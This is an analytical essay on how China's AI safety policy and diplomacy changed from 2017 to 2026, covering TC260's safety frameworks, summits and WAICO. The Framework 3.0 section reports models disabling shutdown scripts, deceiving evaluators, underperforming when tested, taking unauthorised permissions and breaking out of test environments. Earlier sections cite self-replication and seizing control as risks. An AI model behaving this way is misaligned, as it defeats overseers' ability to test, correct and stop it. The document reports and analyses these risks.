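# China's turn toward international engagement on frontier AI safety, 2023–2025

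## China's position on AI before 2023

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set the goals of matching the leading countries in AI by 2020 and making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Between 2023 and 2025 the government also took up AI safety and international governance. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and a few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of the most advanced AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that lists loss of human control among those risks. In July 2025 China proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

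Analysts agree that all this happened but disagree about whether anyone in power changed their mind. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials share the worry about extreme risks. He also granted that the Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often complained of being cut out of international rule-making, which is reason enough to sign. A year later, Alex Colville argued in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that much of the apparent agreement is imaginary, because the Chinese state puts the regime's political security first when it regulates for "AI safety". They disagree partly because Sheehan starts from what senior scientists were publishing, while Colville starts from what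 the internet regulator makes companies do. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position, arguing that safety had become a legitimate policy priority in China but ranked below economic growth.

### The 2017 plan

The usual label for Chinese policy before 2023 is "development-first". The text of the plan mostly bears it out. These are its targets, from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a group of China specialists:

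| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and regulations; an ability to assess and control AI security |
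| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

(A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the exchange rate of 2021.)

The industry columns contain figures and the last column does not, which fairly reflects the plan's priorities. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. It acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and called for AI to be adopted quickly in national defence. It also presented AI as a tool of government that could detect shifts in the public's mood early and so help keep society stable.

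The State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle international relations, and it called for "forward-looking prevention" of such risks. It wanted to set up an early-warning system, hold developers accountable for their designs, and evaluate how complex and uncertain AI systems are and how well people can work out why they behave as they do. Its main concerns were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

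The State Council's plan discusses international governance in two chapters. The chapter on law and ethics promises that China will take an active part in the global governance of AI and study shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". "Robot alienation" seems to mean machines turning away from the purposes of the people who made them. The chapter on resources calls for promoting the establishment of international AI organisations and writing international standards jointly with others. It lists these goals alongside helping Chinese firms buy companies abroad and spreading Chinese AI along the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment. The idea of a new international body therefore began as part of a commercial strategy, eight years before China proposed one.

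*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) collects comments on China's AI plan by its translators, whose readings differ somewhat. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a Santa's list and thought some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, though the plan as a whole had real money and political capital behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster found its attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted" and thought the science ministry was using the plan to stay relevant. On either reading, the plan's line about robot alienation shows that someone involved in the drafting had the idea and that nobody removed it, but it is poor evidence that the leadership was worried.

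### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from weapons built with AI's help or from AI that people cannot control. Lost jobs and biased court software can be serious without being catastrophic in this sense, and most of the worries in the 2017 plan are of this kind.

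Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese term, *shikong*, is less settled. In December 2025, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that Chinese writing still had no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary proposed that *shikong* occurs when a system does not work towards the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition is close to the usual international meaning, but the first is much broader and could cover a plain malfunction. The glossary also includes terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most English-speaking researchers would call misuse. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong*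 may therefore mean something other than people losing the ability to control an AI system.

### One word for safety and security

A bigger difficulty is that *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. Chinese leaders use *anquan* for both, and also for the stability of the political system.

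Xi used the stock phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* in 2018 at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group. DigiChina translated nearly the same words in the 2017 plan as "safe, reliable, and controllable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese documents, rendered Xi's call as "the security, reliability, and control" of AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019). The phrase can be read technically, as a call for systems that do not fail and that obey their operators, or politically, as a call for technology that does not threaten the state and remains under its control. Sheehan judged from the context that for years senior leaders had meant national security and sovereign control.

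"Controllable" can also mean made in China. In a white paper on AI *anquan* (DigiChina translation, 2019), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, called for a "secure and controllable" roadmap for chips and basic algorithms to end dependence on foreign suppliers, which it called the "stranglehold" problem. It used AI *anquan* to cover flawed algorithms, leaked data, unemployment and threats to the political system, as well as the use of AI *for* security, including censorship and the monitoring of public opinion.

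The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. In May 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, using "security" in its own English title. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), uses "safety" on the ground that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. Yet the first entry in the standard's list of main risks is content that incites people to subvert state power, which readers would hardly guess from CSET's title. Context is usually the best guide to the meaning. A mention of biosecurity or industrial accidents suggests "safety", while a mention of rumours or separatism suggests "security".

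### Who makes the policy

Party leaders set the direction. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi had managed AI rules in detail up to then; Xi's 2018 phrase gave officials a goal and left them to work out how to meet it. The State Council issues national plans and prepares laws for the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and data, wrote the first binding rules on algorithms, often with help from scholars attached to other ministries, and then had those ministries co-sign them. The science ministry steered the 2017 plan and the work on ethics. The foreign ministry deals with other governments and the United Nations. TC260, the standards committee behind the 2024 draft, works under the CAC and turns general aims into technical requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese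 standards, reported that TC260's January 2021 guidelines on AI's "ethical security risks" covered damage to social values, individual rights and fairness.

These bodies compete for influence, so a document from one of them does not necessarily represent China's position as a whole. Documents also differ in legal force: guidelines are advisory, while regulators can enforce binding rules. Technical standards fall in between because they gain force when a regulator uses them as a test. Colville points out that companies must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

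### Ethical norms and content rules, 2021–2022

On 25 September 2021, an expert committee attached to the science ministry published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee, which in 2019 had issued eight broad principles, one of them "safe/secure and controllable". The norms went further by giving people the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or shut a system down at any time, according to the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Later readers picked out the norms' instruction to "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

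Sheehan treats that sentence as the first hint that concern about frontier AI was reaching policy. He may be right, and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, signed a warning about extreme AI risks with leading Western scientists in 2023. But the sentence closes a list of users' rights, and the committee introduced the norms by referring to public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. In the complete Chinese text on the science ministry's website, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the committee also asked suppliers to prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system. This is sensible advice for ordinary systems, such as delivery robots, as well as for superhuman ones. CSET's editors add that the norms include no means of enforcement or penalties.

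According to Sheehan, China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over news apps. In 2017 the Party moved against the news apps of ByteDance, the company later known for TikTok, because algorithms rather than editors were deciding what users read. The CAC and three other bodies issued the rules on 31 December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Platforms had to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. After an outcry over food couriers' working conditions, the drafters added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Users also gained the right to switch recommendations off. Developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to enter them in a government registry, disclose their training data, and complete a self-assessment of their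 *anquan*. Sheehan says these assessments were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights.

The CAC wanted companies to take the provisions seriously. In April 2022, it told its provincial offices to run a campaign to put them into effect (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, 2022). The science ministry's norms were not backed by any comparable effort.

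On 25 November 2022, China issued rules on "deep synthesis". The term covers text, images, sound and video that an algorithm generates or alters, and the technology company Tencent had promoted it as less alarming than "deepfakes". China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the rules as a departmental rule, which makes them binding. Providers had to register users under their real names, label synthetic content that might mislead the public, and keep to "the correct political direction". OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after China issued the rules, and within months the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was drafting more.

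These rules do not look like a bid to lead the world in AI governance. Sheehan called that motive a "nice-to-have" for the people who wrote them, much less important than control of information, the social effects of AI and the health of the industry. The provisions on recommendation algorithms do not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and nobody used the term "deep synthesis" in debates abroad. This judgement covers only domestic regulation, and diplomats may have had other aims.

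At least one prominent Chinese scientist had warned of catastrophic risk from AI before 2023. Gao Wen directs a major AI laboratory and is, by Sheehan's account, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. A paper he co-wrote in 2021 argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, might repeatedly improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence, and that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared countermeasures. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021) recommended that China take an active part in writing international AI rules, on the grounds that this would create good conditions for Chinese AI companies to expand around the world. One influential adviser was therefore making both a safety argument and a commercial argument before the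 government had acted on either. The candidate explanations for China's later international engagement are that its leaders came to share the scientists' fear, that they did not want others to write the rules without them, that they saw a chance to win influence and markets abroad, and that they were expressing an old concern with political control in new international terms.

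## What China's official documents say about frontier AI risk

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), a statement addressed to all governments, repeats the sentence about human control from the 2021 ethical norms in slightly different words. In the fifth of eleven proposals, the ministry asks organisations that develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the same sentence, it also asks for more explainable systems and more accurate data. It does not explain how a developer would comply or what might happen otherwise. The ministry comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk when it calls for stopping terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI and asks major countries to be prudent about military uses.

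The ministry was more specific about what it wanted from other countries. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The ministry also asks providers to obey the laws of each country they sell to, condemns the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The text is consistent with a fear of losing control of AI, but also with wanting only access to chips and a say in how AI is governed.

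### What the Party leadership added, 2024–2025

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the course of economic reform. Its decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This appears in the chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster response, biosafety, and food and drugs. Those topics suggest that the Central Committee meant *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", at least partly in the sense of preventing accidents. But the clause directly before it is about cybersecurity, and elsewhere the decision treats AI as a strategic industry to promote and as something to manage on the internet. Official commentary left the scope unclear. The Party's study guide to the decision warned against unrestrained growth at the expense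 of safety, which sounds like concern about the technology itself, but the guide did not set up an oversight system.

Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. He spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks, and repeated his 2018 formula that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. This time he also named ways to achieve this: laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Much of what he said was about self-reliance in chips and basic software.

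Zheng Nanning, a scientist, briefed the Politburo that day. *Special Edition*, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy that follows Chinese AI safety, reports that at the World AI Conference a few months later Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better versions of itself. Gao Wen, who had led an earlier session, held much the same view. The leadership has therefore twice chosen a briefer who takes the danger seriously. The public record does not show whether either of them raised it in their briefings.

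### The first Safety Framework, September 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which is guidance and not law, goes into far more detail than the leaders had. It lists 26 risks in two groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology, such as biased models, poisoned training data, and insecure software. "Application" risks come from its use, and the framework divides them into risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics. The framework also lists technical countermeasures and broader governance measures, and closes with a table that matches every risk to its remedies.

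The committee warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It says developers should remove features that people might abuse and get better at tracing what their systems are used for. In a separate passage on data, it asks them to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data. These measures address the problem, but they are partial and set no test or threshold.

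The committee lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". The committee's table gives only one technical countermeasure, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. It prescribes the same measure for AI's effects on the "traditional social order".

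An emergency switch on an AI system in a power grid would help if that system misbehaved, but it would do little about a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. Some general measures are more relevant. One is a proposal to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, but the table lists it for all thirteen application risks. The 2024 document therefore describes an AI takeover but contains no plan specific to one.

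TC260 also lists as an inherent risk that "certain countries" use technology barriers and export controls to disrupt the AI supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools. The same inventory includes AI-generated content that threatens "ideological security". It covers both American trade policy and AI that copies itself because both count as threats to *anquan*.

### Version 2.0, September 2025

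TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says it keeps the same structure and adds detail, chiefly a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them. In the closest English reading of the framework, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to everything that others build on it, and criminals can retrain it into what TC260 calls a "malicious model". TC260 proposes assessing these flaws more thoroughly, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Acknowledging these risks is still notable for a government that had generally supported open models.

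On weapons, the drafters now warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, again using *shikong* in its broad sense. TC260 worries that extremists could obtain such knowledge from models that look up outside documents as they answer. One of the remedies that Sheehan and Singer quote is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which does not affect the documents a model looks up later. TC260 had already asked for this exclusion in 2024 in nearly the same words.

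The section on human control improved more. A new appendix on trustworthy AI opens with the principle that people should make the final decision at critical stages, and the committee suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These are concrete mechanisms, but they work only if the system does not interfere with them. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer on version 2.0, thought its treatment of extreme risks was one of the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy.

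Version 2.0 also grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Each industry's regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own field.

TC260 has turned some of this guidance into technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft outline of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading.

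Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in 2026 TC260 proposed eight standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. TC260's report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covered limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The first standards to take effect thus concerned online content, the CAC's oldest interest, while measures that bear on loss of control were still proposals.

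### Version 3.0, September 2026

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the bodies that drafted it under the CAC's guidance included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. The tone has changed considerably from earlier versions, and the preface now states that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape their foresight and control. The principles now include studying agreed norms for AI's "catastrophic risks". A new fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, borrows Xi's April 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

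The most telling change is that TC260 now lists several warning signs of AI slipping out of human control as faults of existing models, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. It says that to complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get round safety measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. The introduction to the list of risks still mentions loss of human control as a possible long-run effect on society.

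A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. Another model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng Youde, 2026) probably describes the same incident when it recounts how agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another box covers agents that launch cyberattacks without being asked.

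The new version has an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, presents agents as the main reason for the revision, because their actions in software now have physical effects. In a longer Chinese version, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer adds that the drafters banned certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. The new version still lists export controls as a risk, and now includes services among the things a foreign country might cut off.

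### How the wording on loss of control changed

The table sets the five texts side by side, with the wording of version 2.0 as Sheehan and Singer report it.

| Text | Wording | Where it stands | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | End of a list of users' rights | Users may refuse a system or shut it down |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Fifth of eleven proposals | Testing by level of risk; traceable systems |
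| Framework 1.0, 2024 | AI may copy itself and attempt "to seize control from humans" | Last of the ethical risks, placed in the future | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" | First principle in an appendix | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Models may deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions | Among the faults of existing models; prevention is also a governing principle | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

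Between 2021 and 2023, what the documents said about the risk barely changed, though their audience did. The larger change came in the Framework, which described a speculative danger in 2024 and observed behaviour in 2026. This supports the view that Chinese experts, at least, came to share the concern. A committee interested only in status abroad could have repeated the 2023 sentence every year, and would have had little reason to discuss shutdown scripts. The remedies developed less steadily than the descriptions of the risk, and the general principle in version 3.0 is vaguer than the circuit breakers of 2025.

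### Whether the Framework is for foreigners or for Chinese agencies

If TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreign readers, it is better evidence about China's diplomacy than about Chinese thinking on risk. Some details suggest that the committee had foreign readers in mind. It said it wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and all three versions have an official English text. Version 3.0 also promotes WAICO, the international organisation that China founded in July 2026.

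Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judged version 2.0 to be mainly domestic. The first version had quickly led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released the second at a Chinese cybersecurity event although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. China took a different, vaguer proposal about spreading the use of AI to the UN. Wen's comments on version 3.0 also suggest a domestic focus. He told his interviewer that regulators may use the guidance to assess companies, even though it is not mandatory.

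The timing of version 3.0 also supports them. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that on 14 September, the day of its release, a foreign ministry spokesman sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, over an essay on AI's dangers. The ministry dismissed Amodei's call to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The rebuke is compatible with the Framework, since Amodei had also described AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states, and the Chinese government could share his fears and still reject an American plan for dealing with them. But if the government had wanted the Framework chiefly to impress foreigners, it would probably have published it on a different day.

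Documents written for a domestic audience may still not reflect what their drafters believe, because agencies also write for each other. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, the CAC has a reason to identify new risks in each September's update.

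### What may be said and what comes first

Version 3.0 contains the strongest language in any of these documents. In its first principle, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to the survival and development of humanity. In version 1.0, TC260 had named only national security, the public interest and individual rights in that principle. The committee does not rank these risks in the principle.

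Chinese institutions that have ranked AI risks have not put loss of control near the top. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, sorted risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it rated loss of control "medium-low priority", below leaks from chatbots, because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon.

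The academy's testing shows a similar gap. Its safety benchmark covered a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, pointed out that a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the academy added deception and loss of control to the benchmark in February 2026. The ranking may therefore be changing, and it predates the incidents that TC260 cites in version 3.0.

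Informed observers were still cautious that spring. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that the Chinese debate still focused on chip restrictions, model filings and compliance with content rules. Even in September, days after the release of version 3.0, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

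In version 3.0, as in version 1.0, TC260 tells readers to put the innovative development of AI first. The texts show that Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control publicly and in some detail, but they cannot show what the government would give up to prevent it.

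## What China signed, proposed and built abroad

Diplomacy is a slightly better test of what China would give up, because other governments help write international agreements and a government that dislikes the terms can stay out. Between 2023 and 2026, China signed several agreements on AI, turned down at least two, and founded an organisation of its own.

### Bletchley, November 2023

China was among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that pursues something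 its makers did not want. This was a stronger account of the danger than the one in China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks earlier.

Signing committed China to very little. The declaration is not binding and contains no test, threshold or deadline for governments to meet. The participants agreed to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. A government whose regulators mainly checked chatbots for subversive content could sign without changing its policies. The participants also welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their own AI, which was already a Chinese priority.

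China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. Wu said Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the delegation promoted China's own initiative, asked for developing countries to have more say, and urged governments to give development and security equal weight. On AI safety, the summit's subject, Xinhua reported only a general call to strengthen "technology risk management and control". The agency may have left things out, but its readers would have thought Wu went to Britain mainly to speak for the developing world.

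### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced two government statements. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the text published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *The AI Seoul Summit*, a guide by the US think tank CSIS, explains that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from this group means little.

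Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China did take part in the talks on the ministers' statement but did not sign it. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. The examples in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed, so the signatories were not all Western.

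China may have refused to sign the Seoul statement because it committed governments to work out common limits, which others might later have held China to. That commitment was the main difference from the Bletchley Declaration. This motive is a guess, but it fits what Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in 2026, that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone, as reported in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Disbelief in the risks is an unlikely reason, since TC260 listed much the same dangers in its Safety Framework four months after the refusal.

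### The United States and the United Nations, 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden announced government talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The consultancy Concordia AI suggests in its review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), that the officials may have discussed loss of control and catastrophic misuse, since the director of the US AI Safety Institute took part. The director's attendance is weak evidence of what was discussed.

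The talks did lead to one agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a non-binding declaration containing much the same principle at a conference on military AI in Seoul, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

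The Seoul conference's blueprint was much broader than the statement with Biden, and also covered human oversight, risk assessment and international law across military AI. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) says China opted out "likely for strategic reasons". India and Israel did not sign either. The statement with Biden covered a single decision, provided for no inspections, and treated China as the equal of the United States. It left both militaries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University later called a total ban on AI in nuclear systems unrealistic and proposed more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

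In 2024 China and the United States backed each other's AI proposals at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. In March China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covered testing, ways for outsiders to report misuse, and digital divides. In July the United States and more than 140 other countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and technology. The Chinese text included calls for more technology sharing, training data in more languages, and safeguards against malicious use.

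Neither government gave up anything by co-sponsoring, but China put more work into its own subject, capacity-building. In September it announced an action plan for capacity-building, and in December it set up a "Group of Friends" at the UN to promote it. The group had met twice by the time China and the United Kingdom held their first government talks on AI in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

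### Paris and Shanghai, 2025

Xi and President Emmanuel Macron of France, which would host the next summit, also included AI governance in a joint statement in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among 58 countries that signed the closing appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States, which warned against "excessive regulation", and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Both had signed in Seoul nine months earlier, when China did not. Appeals for openness and inclusion suited China, which had complained of being shut out, so its signature is weak evidence of its view of catastrophic risk.

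In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after President Donald Trump published a plan to cut regulation and secure American dominance in AI. Li said that AI's risks had drawn wide attention and that more consensus was needed on how to balance development and security. He complained of a shortage of chips and computing power, and warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would limit AI to a few countries and companies. He also offered to share China's advances, particularly with developing countries.

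Concordia AI staff who heard the speech noted that Li wanted AI to always remain under human control. They found his main messages very similar to those of his 2024 speech. According to them, no official of his rank had attended the conference before 2024, so the leadership had raised the conference's standing without saying much new about safety.

The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with thirteen proposals, several of which were unusually practical. One was for countries to share platforms for safety testing and recognise each other's results. That would be a serious commitment, because a British regulator, for example, would have to trust a test done in Shanghai. But the plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and it named no agency to carry it out.

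Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. It would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as a way to support "open, inclusive and equitable" development. At a ministerial meeting, a vice foreign minister invited the more than thirty countries and international organisations present to help design it. The science minister told the same meeting that monopolies and unequal access were among the main challenges in AI. The official summary gave safety little emphasis.

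### WAICO

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders were thirteen Asian countries (counting Russia), ten African, four Latin American and two European (Belarus and Serbia). Eight more countries had joined by the time SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), bringing the total to 37. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. Apart from China, only three of the countries at Bletchley (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) have joined. The United States is not a member, so WAICO cannot settle anything between it and China, the two countries that build the most advanced models.

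Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. It states four purposes. The first three concern making AI available to all, fair international cooperation, and access to the technology. The fourth is to address AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI. The table compares the functions that Magliveras lists with the Action Plan's proposals, as Concordia AI reported them.

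| Subject | Action Plan, July 2025 | WAICO's functions, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Shared platforms and mutually recognised tests | None listed |
| Warnings about threats | A global framework for "threat information sharing" | None listed |
| Open-source AI | A compliance system and technical safety guidelines | Joint efforts to build an open-source ecosystem |
| Standards | Faster work on safety, industry and ethics standards in existing international bodies | Aligning members' strategies, rules and technical standards |
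| Access | Support for developing countries | Capacity-building and a platform to match supply with demand |

WAICO could still take up safety, because its members could agree safety standards as part of aligning their rules, and its governing Council may set up working groups on any subject. But the most specific safety ideas of 2025 did not become functions of WAICO, which China proposed on the same occasion.

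WAICO membership carries few obligations. Members pay annual contributions and can leave on a year's notice. The Council decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach one. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China has taken on hosting and promoting WAICO, but nothing Magliveras describes would restrict a Chinese developer.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that WAICO operates outside the UN system. This is a change from 2023, when China backed discussions at the UN about such a body. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

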